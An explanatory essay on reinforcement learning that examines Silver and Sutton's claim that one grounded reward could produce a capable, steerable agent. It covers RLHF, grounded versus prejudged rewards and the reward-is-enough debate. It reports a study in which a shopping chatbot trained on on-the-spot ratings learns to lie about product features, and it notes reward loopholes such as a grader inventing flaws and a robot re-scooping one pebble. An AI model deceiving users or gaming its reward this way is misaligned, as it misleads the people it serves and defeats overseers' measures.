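# Can one grounded reward produce a broadly capable agent that also follows instructions?

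## The question and the reinforcement learning it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, the reward being a number that it receives after each thing it does. Two of the field's best-known researchers, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that the next large gains in AI would come from programs that learn this way, from the results of their own actions, rather than mainly from human writing. On the way they raise a difficulty for their own position and answer it, in three steps:

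- A single reward, pursued well enough in a complex world, may be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal there can demand many skills.
- An agent that pursues one reward does not look like an assistant that people can steer reliably towards whatever they happen to want.
- A reward that combines measured signals to suit the user's goal, and that changes with the user's feedback, might give both the breadth and the steering.

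Silver and Sutton present all of this cautiously. They say only that the opening step has been argued, citing *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper they wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. They sketch the last step as one of several possible approaches and report no experiment that tests it.

### How reinforcement learning works

A small robot that gathers pebbles in a garden can illustrate reinforcement learning. Its control program is the agent, and everything outside that program is the environment, including the lawn, the stream, the owner and the robot's battery. At each step the agent receives an observation (a camera image and a battery reading), chooses an action (walk forward, or scoop) and receives a reward of one point for every pebble it scoops. Nobody tells the robot where the pebbles are or how to reach them.

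Suppose the robot starts each morning at the shed with one pebble at its feet. Five more lie together in the stream, three steps away. One scoop lifts every pebble within reach, and the battery lasts four actions. The robot can scoop the near pebble first and reach the stream with no charge left to scoop again, or it can walk straight to the stream and collect five.

To compare the two plans, the agent needs a single figure for a whole sequence of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted return:

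G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 0.9, scooping the near pebble at once has a return of 1, and walking to the stream has a return of 0.9³ × 5, about 3.6. With γ = 0.5, walking to the stream has a return of only about 0.6, so scooping the near pebble is better. Two robots with the same reward can therefore behave differently if their discount factors differ. If a task has no natural end, a γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite.

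A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and learning means changing the policy so that the expected return goes up. Most methods rely on a value function, which gives the return that the agent can expect from a given situation s if it follows policy π from there on:

v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s]

Under the policy "walk to the stream, then scoop", with γ = 0.9, the value is 5 at the stream, 4.5 one step before it, 4.05 two steps before it and about 3.6 at the shed. Values matter because rewards often come late. The robot gets no reward while it walks, so only the rising values show that it is making progress.

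The robot starts without these figures and has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, does so by correcting each estimate with the help of the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the situation that follows s, and α is the size of the correction. If every estimate starts at zero and α is one half, the first trip moves the estimate for the stream halfway from 0 to 5, to 2.5. The estimates for earlier places stay at zero because the place after each of them still had an estimate of zero when the robot passed. On the second trip, the estimate for the place just before the stream rises to half of 0.9 × 2.5, about 1.1. Over further trips, the increases spread back to the shed, until walking past the near pebble scores higher than scooping it.

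None of this happens unless the robot reaches the stream. A robot that scooped the near pebble on its first morning could keep doing so forever for a small, dependable reward, and its estimates would never reflect what it was missing. This is the problem of exploration. A crude remedy is to make the agent act at random some of the time. Silver and Sutton mention more refined methods that use optimism or curiosity to push an agent towards what it has not tried. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what their actions will lead to, so they can compare plans without carrying each one out.

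The steering objection applies to this robot. If the owner calls out for the rake, the robot receives those words as one more part of its observation. Training has strengthened only the behaviour that leads to pebbles, so it doesn't make the robot fetch the rake unless the owner gives it pebbles for doing so.

### How language models came to follow instructions

For a long time, the successes of reinforcement learning resembled the pebble robot, with a simulator and one clear reward. Silver and Sutton list examples including backgammon, Go, chess, poker, StarCraft II and the Rubik's cube. They say these agents never progressed to open-ended problems, where many things matter and no one has written down a precise reward. Large language models handled a much broader range of problems, using a different method.

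The route begins with pretraining. At each point in a huge body of human text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The model becomes very good at continuing text, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since many documents that contain a question are lists of questions.

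Training on human preferences closes much of that gap. Developers usually begin with example answers that people have written, and train the model to imitate them. Raters then compare pairs of the model's own answers to the same request, and the developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. A common version assumes that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. If two answers score the same, the formula gives even odds; a lead of two points gives odds of about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The observation is the conversation so far and the action is the answer.

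Because the requests in this training vary widely and raters favour answers that fulfil the request, the model learns to treat a request as something to carry out. The reward is still a single number, but it measures a human rater's opinion of the answer, usually given before anyone has acted on the answer.

Silver and Sutton think the field dropped a good deal of reinforcement learning in the process. They write that human judgement replaced the value function and that knowledge from human text reduced the need to explore. Many RLHF systems do train a value function, but it typically predicts reward only up to the end of an answer, not longer-term outcomes such as a user's health six months after they take the advice.

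More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. For code, the check can be a set of tests. Silver and Sutton cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose researchers reported that a model developed advanced problem-solving strategies when they rewarded results instead of teaching it the method. This training requires an automatic check, which doesn't exist for tasks such as writing a tactful letter of condolence.

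This history strengthens the steering objection. Verifiable rewards have mostly made models better at solving problems, while models learned to follow instructions largely from human examples and ratings. Silver and Sutton want future agents to depend much less on that kind of data.

### Why human data might set a ceiling

Part of Silver and Sutton's case is that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, coding and science. They write that progress from supervised learning alone is demonstrably slowing, but they give no measurement of the slowdown.

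The more interesting part of the argument is that existing text, besides being in short supply, cannot contain answers nobody has found, such as the proof of an unproved theorem. An agent that imitates people also copies their errors. Silver and Sutton imagine that an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago would have explained physical events by spirits, while one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People revised these explanations by running experiments and changing their minds in response to the results, which an agent that only imitates cannot do.

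Ratings also limit what an agent can learn, because training pushes it away from any good but unfamiliar strategy that a rater scores badly. Silver and Sutton say this usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. That seems too strong as a general claim, since people can often recognise good work they could not have produced. Many mathematicians, for example, can check a proof they would never have found. The limit is what raters can recognise as good. It is most restrictive where quality shows only in the consequences, as with a drug or a business plan, and measuring the consequences would help most there.

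Their best evidence that experience can go beyond human data comes from games and formal mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by working with a system that checks each step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both programs worked under exact rules, and their results could be checked easily and reliably, so they are better evidence that experience can go beyond human data than that the same approach would work for fitness or global warming.

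AlphaProof also bears on a disagreement about what human data is good for. In an interview with Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the common view that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it gets some answers right, and that experience can then build on those successes. Sutton rejected this because a prior has to be about something real, and he does not think that imitating what people wrote supplies one. AlphaProof began with human proofs, so its record fits Patel's view at least as well as Sutton's, although it cannot show that the human proofs were necessary.

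Both men have since founded companies to pursue learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company formed in November 2025, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. On 27 April 2026 the company announced a first funding round of $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, which Muvija M, reporting for Reuters, described as Europe's largest seed round to date. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, Nvidia and Google took part, and the British Business Bank, a public institution, put in $20 million. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing as investors at Sequoia, describe a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. Sutton announced in July 2026 that he was leaving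 John Carmack's Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* places the company in Toronto and says its long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, but mentions no funding. The two companies may differ over where the experience should come from. Ineffable intends to train its agents in simulated environments, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning for as long as it runs.

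## What makes a reward grounded

A grounded reward measures what an action caused in the world. A prejudged reward comes from a person, or a model of a person, who rates the action without seeing its results. In Silver and Sutton's example, an assistant writes a cake recipe. The reward is prejudged if a pastry chef scores the recipe after only reading it, and grounded if the user bakes the cake, eats a slice and reports how it tasted.

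One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the reward would change if the same action had led to a different outcome. If the cake had come out dry, the chef's eight would be the same, but the eater's report would be worse.

Both of these rewards come from people, so "grounded" does not mean "non-human". Silver and Sutton blur this when they write of "grounded, non-human reward signals", but they also count a user's report of tiredness after exercise as grounded. They compare the agent to a dog, which learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience. Whether the person is an expert doesn't matter either, since a chef who tastes the cake also gives a grounded reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by occasional human inspection. That reward is grounded because the inspector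 looks at the kitchen rather than the robot's plan for cleaning it.

A reward computed by software can still be a prejudgment. The reward model in RLHF, for example, predicts what a rater would think of an answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, calls this reward "just a vibe check", a stand-in for solving the problem.

### Some harder cases

An exam result is a grounded reward for a tutoring agent because it depends on what the student learned. Although the examiner uses judgement, they apply it to the student's answers, which are a consequence of the teaching. If the agent writes an exam essay itself, the examiner is rating the agent's own action, so the reward is prejudged. A grounded reward can still be a poor measure of the goal. For example, a student may pass a Spanish exam by drilling past papers but be unable to order lunch in Spanish.

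A passed unit test is grounded in what a program does. The test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the output with what a programmer expected. It doesn't measure whether the software is useful to anyone, and a small set of tests leaves most inputs unchecked. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* treats tests as a quick way to check code only if they have ample coverage. Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem leaves a similar gap. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors.

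Company profit is grounded too, since it depends on what customers bought and what the company spent. But an agent could raise this year's profit by skipping maintenance, and the cost would appear only when a machine broke. A patient's reported pain level is also grounded, although it is subjective. It can mislead if a painkiller brings relief while an untreated injury gets worse.

Whether a thumbs-up is grounded depends on the agent's task. Silver and Sutton include likes in their list of grounded signals, and for an agent that writes posts to be popular, a like is the effect the agent is meant to produce. For a health agent, a thumbs-up from a user who has just read the advice is prejudged, because the user hasn't tried it yet. An agent can learn to get that thumbs-up without giving good advice. If the same user rates the advice after following it for a month, the reward is grounded.

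A language model that reads an answer and grades it gives a prejudged reward. How much this matters depends on how much of the answer's quality is visible on the page. A proof is valid or invalid as it stands, so a careful reader has nothing to wait for, and Shao and colleagues took advantage of this. Mathematicians scored proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a language model to predict the scores. For a prediction s′ when the experts' score was s, this grader received a reward of

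1 − |s′ − s|

The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and multiplied the grader's reward by the result. They then used the finished grader to reward a model that wrote proofs. With a great deal of computation for each problem, the resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human contestant scored 90.

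### Degrees of grounding

A reward is more grounded when it reflects more of the real consequences. Silver and Sutton count measurements from a materials simulator as grounded, although a simulator contains only the physics that people have put into it. If a new material breaks in a way the programmers did not foresee, the simulator may miss a failure that a laboratory test will catch. The laboratory test may in turn miss what twenty years of weather would do to the material in a bridge.

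In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an intermediate degree of grounding, in which a rater sees a simulated outcome before rating. Their main setting is an online shop where a chatbot can see the features of three products and the shopper has to ask about them. For example, the shopper may need a television with 8K resolution.

Let s stand for the facts about the products and z for the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what the shopper buys. U(s, z) is how well that choice turns out. In simplified form, a rating on the spot reflects

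Σ_s b(s | z) U(s, z)

where b(s | z) is how likely the shopper thinks the facts s are. A rating in hindsight reflects

Σ_s P(s) U(s, z)

where P(s) comes from a model that has not seen the conversation. The chatbot can therefore raise the on-the-spot rating by changing what the shopper believes, even if the belief is false. It can raise the hindsight rating only by leading the shopper to a better choice.

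Suppose that none of the televisions has 8K resolution, and that a good purchase is worth 1 and a bad one −1. The chatbot says that one does, and the shopper, who is 90% sure that this is true, buys it. The on-the-spot value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1 if the model has the facts right. If the chatbot tells the truth, the shopper buys nothing and both values are 0. The chatbot therefore earns more by lying than by telling the truth when it is trained on the on-the-spot value, but less when it is trained on the hindsight value.

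Liang and colleagues trained one version of a small open model on each kind of rating. A larger model played the shopper, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. They then tested the two versions on a total of 200 people, who rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
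|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome was known, the two chatbots got nearly the same ratings, although one of them left people much worse off. This is good evidence that it can matter a lot whether raters see the consequences, even simulated ones. Hindsight was easy in this setting, though, because a shopper finds out quickly whether a television has 8K resolution. The effects of a diet or a business plan are slow to appear and hard to trace to the advice.

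### The ceiling argument

Silver and Sutton's claim that prejudged rewards put a ceiling on an agent's performance rests on an argument that one can set out as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to do whatever earns a high reward.
2. When the reward is prejudged, the actions that earn a high reward are the ones that raters expect to work.
3. Raters undervalue some strategies that are better than any they know.
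4. Training therefore steers the agent away from those strategies.
5. So the agent cannot surpass its raters.

The argument is convincing where it concerns steering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, yet it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. An expert scoring each move as it was played would probably have marked it down, but would have rewarded it if judging by who won the game.

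The conclusion that the agent cannot surpass its raters follows only if raters undervalue *every* strategy better than their own, and experiments show that they don't. DeepMind (2017) described how people with no technical experience taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, in some cases with as little as 30 minutes of feedback. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, after adjustment for length. The model surpassed the human writers by the raters' own standards, though the raters may have missed still better summaries. The proof-writing system of Shao and colleagues is a more striking case because its reward came from a grader that learned from human scores.

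Leike and colleagues base their approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, users can train agents to do things they couldn't do themselves. This counts against Silver and Sutton only in part, because a person who evaluates an outcome in the world is giving a grounded reward. The objection applies fully when a person can judge the work itself, such as a proof or a summary. Leike and colleagues also accept that some human feedback limits agents. For instance, a user must already know nearly the best behaviour to demonstrate it, and an agent that follows demonstrations typically does not become strongly superhuman.

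Good work can be hard to recognise. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* adds that checking an answer is likely to be harder than finding one when something is working against the checker. Training can create that situation because it favours any answer that the rater overrates, for whatever reason. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike expects RLHF to start failing at some point because AI systems take on harder tasks while people's ability to evaluate them reliably does not improve to match. Leike and colleagues had earlier proposed using trained agents to help people evaluate the next agents, which would let people evaluate harder tasks if the helpers were reliable.

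Grounded rewards can take an agent beyond what raters can recognise, but they take longer to obtain. A dietitian can rate the bison diet in a minute, whereas measuring its actual effects takes years. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about drug trials, though they suggest the delay might keep AI from improving itself too fast.

They also write that grounded rewards are *necessary* for discovering ideas far beyond human knowledge, which overlooks how much an agent can learn without any reward. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) compares a failed test, an error message and a colleague's explanation of the same bug. The failed test shows that something is wrong, the error message may show where, and the colleague can explain why the approach fails and what should replace it, but a reward reduces all of this to one number.

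Experiments with written feedback support the point. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people commented on 100 summaries, a model used the comments to revise the summaries, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the best revisions. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), learning from written feedback beat training on human-written summaries, and adding a reward model trained on simple ratings brought the win rate against human summaries to 50.8%.

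These experiments only reached the human level, and a critic who misses the merits of a new strategy will give bad advice about it, so explanations alone do not remove the limit. An agent needs contact with the world to go beyond what people know, but that contact can take forms other than reward. For example, an agent can read an error message or a laboratory result as an observation and use it to correct its world model, without anyone turning it into a reward.

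### Grounded, scalar, single and fixed

Discussions of "one grounded reward" tend to run together four properties. A reward is grounded if it measures consequences, and scalar if it is one number at each step. It is single if it draws on one signal only, and fixed if it stays the same whatever a user asks for. The pebble robot's reward has all four, which makes it easy to miss that they can come apart:

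- A health monitor that returns heart rate, hours of sleep and steps as three separate numbers is grounded but not scalar.
- A fitness score that adds up those three measurements with set weights is scalar but not single.
- A reward that is one user's Spanish exam result and another user's daily step count, according to what each asked for, is single but not fixed.
- A score for politeness, which a language model gives to every answer regardless of the request, is fixed but not grounded.

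The steering objection is about the last property. If the robot's owner added battery life and tidiness to its reward, the reward would no longer be single, but the robot would still have no reason to fetch the rake on request. A grounded reward could measure whether the rake arrived, so grounding isn't the obstacle. The scalar form isn't either, at least for requests like this one, because an RLHF reward model also produces one number that depends on what the user asked. Silver and Sutton's user-guided reward is meant to stay grounded and scalar while giving up the other two properties.

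The word "single" is also used in more than one sense. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues speak of a "singular" reward and allow a scalar reward to be a weighted combination of objectives. When Silver and Sutton raise the steering objection, they mean an agent that optimises one measured signal, such as profit. Yet they add in a footnote that one may view the user's grounded feedback as a singular reward that forms the agent's overall objective. On that view, the user-guided agent has one fixed reward, the user's satisfaction, and only the signals it uses to pursue that reward change from one request to the next.

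## The argument that one reward demands many skills

Silver and Sutton's first step concerns an agent with a single, fixed reward. The case for this step comes from *Reward is enough*, in which Silver and colleagues propose the reward-is-enough hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as ...". An ability subserves reward if it helps the agent get more of it, as a squirrel's memory helps it eat.

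Worded like that, the hypothesis is about explaining existing abilities. Silver and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that maximising "a singular reward in a single, complex environment" can produce general intelligence, which they define as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. They conjecture that agents learning by trial and error will develop such intelligence in practice. Silver and Sutton need the stronger claim because they want to build capable agents as well as explain them.

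Both claims are separate from the reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can express every goal and which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines. Silver and colleagues argue that skills will appear without anyone rewarding them, because the skills help the agent to earn some other reward. This is more surprising than the idea, which they also accept, that a developer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding a program for each grammatical sentence.

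### The squirrel and the pebble collector

Suppose a squirrel is rewarded only for keeping its hunger down. It has to tell good nuts from bad ones, which takes perception, and get them off the branch, which takes motor control. Food is scarce in winter, so it has to plan where to bury nuts and remember where it put them, or it will go hungry. Other squirrels steal, so it has to mislead them about where its nuts are. Even picking up a nut is harder than it looks, because nuts vary in shape and lie under leaves or snow, and the squirrel's body ages and gets injured.

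The same argument applies to a pebble collector, whose reward of one point for each round pebble seems unrelated to intelligence. Silver and colleagues list skills that an agent may need to collect pebbles effectively. This table gives obstacles that could make each skill useful.

| Obstacle | Skill |
|---|---|
| Only round pebbles count | Classifying pebbles by shape |
| The garden runs out of them | Finding the way to a beach |
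| The sea moves them about | Understanding waves and tides |
| The agent can carry only a few | Using tools and vehicles |
| It can be on only one beach at a time | Persuading people to help |
| The beaches run out too | Quarrying rock and shaping new pebbles |
| Existing machines are too slow | Inventing better ones |
| The work outgrows casual help | Building a company |

The argument behind both examples has four parts:

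1. In a rich environment, an agent cannot earn a high reward without many different skills.
2. A strong enough learner will earn a high reward.
3. It will therefore acquire the skills that its environment repeatedly demands.
4. Almost any reward would do, so nobody has to design one with intelligence in mind.

### How high is a high reward?

Whether an environment demands a skill depends on the score the agent is after. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. For any skill k, let

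B_k = the highest J(π) among policies that lack k

By definition, an agent that scores above B_k must have the skill. The first premise is therefore a claim about where these thresholds lie. It holds if, for many different skills, B_k is well below the score a good agent can reach.

Suppose the garden robot can collect at most 20 pebbles a day if it can't find the beach, 500 if it can't drive, and 5,000 if it can't persuade anyone to help. A robot that collects 3,000 a day must be able to find the beach and drive, but it may be unable to persuade anyone.

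A shortcut raises the thresholds, because the agent can score more without the skills. The robot earns one point for every pebble it scoops, even one it has just dropped. With time for 10,000 actions a day, it could earn 5,000 points by dropping and scooping the same pebble, without leaving the shed. A score of 3,000 would then be no evidence that it could navigate or drive. If its owner thought of the problem, they could close the loophole by counting only new pebbles.

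Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They argue that to maximise cleanliness, the robot must develop perception, memory, language and even the social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) similarly objects that maximising cleanliness could also produce a robot that gets rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to tell the robot what it must not do, and that knowledge comes from outside the reward.

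The possibility that the robot would remove the family is only a partial objection to the claim about intelligence. Removing a family that wants to stay would take planning and social skill, and the hypothesis predicts capable agents rather than considerate ones. A stronger objection is that the robot could take an easier route and throw out all the dishes on its first day. It would then have a clean kitchen and much less reason to learn to talk to children. A reward for cleanliness therefore doesn't have to produce the listed abilities, even in a house full of people.

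In evolution, reproductive success looks like a single reward that produced intelligence, but Glukhov points out that the most successful organisms by biomass are plants, with bacteria a distant second. One reply is that a plant can't walk, so it has little use for most of what a squirrel must learn. Silver and colleagues count an agent's body as part of its environment, and by that definition an oak and the squirrel living in it have different environments. This reply supports the first premise but makes it less useful for prediction, because knowing that the natural world is rich is no longer enough without knowing what the agent can sense and do there. Human intelligence also doesn't show how often a single reward produces intelligence, because people could only ask the question in a world where it had done so.

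The squirrel example raises a doubt about how broad the skills learned from one reward would be. Sutton told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. When Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital objected that squirrels can't prove theorems, he answered that they can get into a bird feeder whatever obstacles people put in the way, and that animals and humans differ only in degree. Perhaps so, but hunger has not led squirrels to learn the things users want help with, such as theorems and Spanish.

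Patel attributes the difference to culture. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that hunting a seal in the Arctic involves too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so people have to copy their elders. Sutton agrees, though he thinks this is a small addition to trial and error. Silver and colleagues can also account for cultural learning, because they treat other people as part of the environment and imitation as one of the skills that maximizing a reward can require. But then much of the environment's richness that leads to human skills consists of other people and what they know. A pebble collector on an empty coast would encounter tides and rocks but have nobody to copy or persuade.

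### Finding the reward

Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that does well at collecting reward, perhaps using algorithms nobody has discovered yet. Given that definition, the second premise can hardly be false. We don't yet know whether anyone can build such an agent, or how much experience it would need. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee, and they concede that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails.

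The problem can be severe when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent receives a reward only after making 20 correct choices in a row, each from four options. Acting at random, it would succeed about once in 4²⁰ attempts, or 1.1 trillion. At one attempt per second, that would take roughly 35,000 years. If each correct choice immediately earned a point, and the agent could retry each choice until it was correct, it would need at most 80 tries.

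Collecting pebbles falls in between. The robot will scoop a few by accident, so it can learn to scoop. A quarry is harder because it produces nothing until the robot has spent years on it. If the discount factor is 0.99 per day, a pebble three years away is worth about one sixty-thousandth of a pebble now. A robot with that discount factor would be right to ignore any quarry that wasn't enormous.

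Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can learn from much more than the reward. It can learn which observations tend to precede reward, predict what its actions will lead to, and watch other agents. These help, but a value function is no use until the agent has received some reward, whereas a world model can improve from the first step. Neither guarantees that the agent will come across a quarry.

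In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, the data scientist Herbert Roitblat argues that reward can only select among the alternatives an agent already has, and cannot create new ones however long the agent tries. His example is a mouse thrown into a cave, which doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. He is right about the mouse, which has no wings, but simple actions can combine into complicated ones. An agent with only ten basic actions has 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 actions, and a program that can type could in principle write any book. The difficulty is finding the good sequences among those already available.

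Glukhov's distinction between optimisation and invention leads to the same place. To send a message over a noisy line, one can repeat it N times. Errors become rarer with each repetition while the cost keeps growing, so the value of the scheme behaves like

R(N) = −αf^N − βN

where f is less than 1, α is the weight given to errors and β is the cost of each repetition. An agent can find the best N by gradual adjustment. It will never arrive in this way at a block code, which adds to each block of data a short summary from which the receiver can repair mistakes. Glukhov concludes that inventions are human creations.

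This follows for an agent that can change only N, but an agent that writes programs could try a block code as easily as another repetition, if it thought of one. Glukhov's general claim about inventions was already doubtful when it was made, because AlphaZero had found new strategies in Go. The education researcher Stephen Downes replied more broadly to Roitblat that he has seen many such arguments, and that neural networks have always eventually managed the tasks they were said to be incapable of. That record is a good reason to distrust claims of impossibility, but it is weaker support for learning from one reward, because many of those networks learned from human examples.

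### What the agent starts with

Trial and error also requires the agent to survive its errors. Silver and colleagues give the example of a newborn gazelle that must run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions. They accept that some knowledge must come before experience, from evolution in animals and from designers in machines. Their claim about learning therefore covers only abilities that the environment demands repeatedly.

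The gazelle's instinct can still be credited to a single reward if the learner is the whole lineage, which kept whatever helped its members reproduce. Learning this way takes an enormous number of lifetimes. Glukhov disputes even this description of evolution, because most genetic variation makes little difference to fitness and the process has no goal. The hypothesis can still hold despite that criticism, since selection can explain why gazelles run without explaining every trait. But evolution is then weaker evidence that a single reward reliably leads to intelligence.

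Roitblat thinks that Silver and colleagues overlook how much a designer contributes. He borrows the term TRICS, "the representations it crucially supposes", from the psychologists Lachter and Bever. They had examined a neural network that seemed to learn the past tense of English verbs with a general method, and found that its designers had encoded the sounds of words in a way that already contained the crucial information. Roitblat sees the same thing in AlphaZero. Its designers supplied the rules, the board as input, a list of possible moves and a search method, so the program never had to discover that it was playing a game or which actions were allowed.

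A reader commenting under Roitblat's essay gives the best short reply, which is that nobody in the dispute thinks a brain starts out blank, and that survival and reproduction shaped the structures it starts with. Sutton takes a similar view of machines. In the Sequoia Capital interview, he says prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects people to copy trained robots instead of training each one from scratch.

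This answers the charge that the hypothesis requires a blank slate, but Roitblat still has a good point about evidence. If an agent starts with a lot of built-in structure, or with a language model trained on human text, we can't tell from its skills alone what the reward contributed. We would have to compare the agent with the same system before it learned from the reward.

### Where to find a rich enough world

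In lecture slides from 2025, Doina Precup, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, says that the natural world is rich enough for reward to be enough. She says that some simulated worlds may be similarly rich, but that most of those used by reinforcement learning researchers are "definitely NOT rich enough".

Sutton is more pessimistic about simulators, which he says leave out details like the wear in a robot's motors and what other people are thinking. Huang objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust to real roads. Sutton's co-founder Khurram Javed replied that this works because large teams of engineers keep correcting the simulator when it fails to match the road. Javed would rather have agents learn their own simulators, which they could correct from experience.

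People would be the hard part of the pebble collector's world to simulate. Beaches and tides are mostly physics, but hiring helpers and building a company require people who can bargain, get bored and resign. Developers could use language models to play them, much as Liang and colleagues did with their simulated shoppers. The agent would then still be learning from human text, but through the characters it met rather than through pretraining. The alternative is to let it practise on real people in real time, which is slow and means its mistakes would harm those people.

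### Would almost any reward do?

Silver and colleagues suggest that the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward. A reward based on hunger, pain or survival time would lead a squirrel to see, move and handle objects. TechTalks reported that Sutton put the point more bluntly in an online debate, saying that the goal is to maximise "an arbitrary reward signal".

A reward that never changes clearly won't produce a capable agent, because the agent can't learn anything from it. Silver and colleagues name battery life as a goal that could require a wide variety of abilities, but whether it does depends on the environment. A robot lost in a forest might need many abilities to keep its battery charged, while one in a house with reliable electricity can just stay on its charger.

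Unlike the pebble count, this reward has a limit, because the battery can be full. Once it is, further skill earns nothing unless something threatens the supply, while there is always another pebble to collect. Hunger can also be satisfied, but a squirrel's food supply keeps running out. A more defensible version of the fourth premise would be that many rewards lead to broad skills if the agent can keep earning more by learning more, or if it must keep learning to keep what it has. Rewards of the first kind are uncomfortable to recommend because they also give the agent a reason to keep acquiring resources without limit.

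Glukhov has a different worry, that no single reward can weigh a skill's benefits against the resources it uses. A web-building spider might catch more with better eyes, for example, but good eyes take a lot of energy to maintain. A single reward seems able to weigh these for the spider, because poor eyesight and wasted energy both affect how many offspring it leaves. Nobody has to decide how much each one matters. The kitchen robot is a harder case, because if its owners care about both clean glasses and unbroken ones, somebody has to decide how many breakages a cleaner kitchen is worth. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) goes further and argues for keeping such objectives separate instead of adding them into one number.

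### Could anything refute the hypothesis?

Roitblat's most basic complaint is that the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the pursuit of reward. He compares this to the doctor in Molière's play who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He also accuses them of confirmation bias, because they describe how each ability could help an agent earn reward and treat that as support, without considering other explanations.

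Sutton largely accepts the point about definitions. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he says that a system with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". He adds that reward is enough "for the problem", not for the solution. On this view, the hypothesis identifies the goal for researchers but not how to achieve it.

Read as a way of understanding behaviour, the hypothesis is indeed safe from refutation. Take any rule of behaviour π and define the reward as

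r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π then earns the maximum, whatever π is. Glukhov argues that crime refutes the principle, because criminals typically earn less over their lives than they could have earned honestly. A defender can always reply that the criminals were maximising something other than income, such as excitement or status. That may be true, but the same kind of reply fits any behaviour, so it doesn't help predict what anyone will do.

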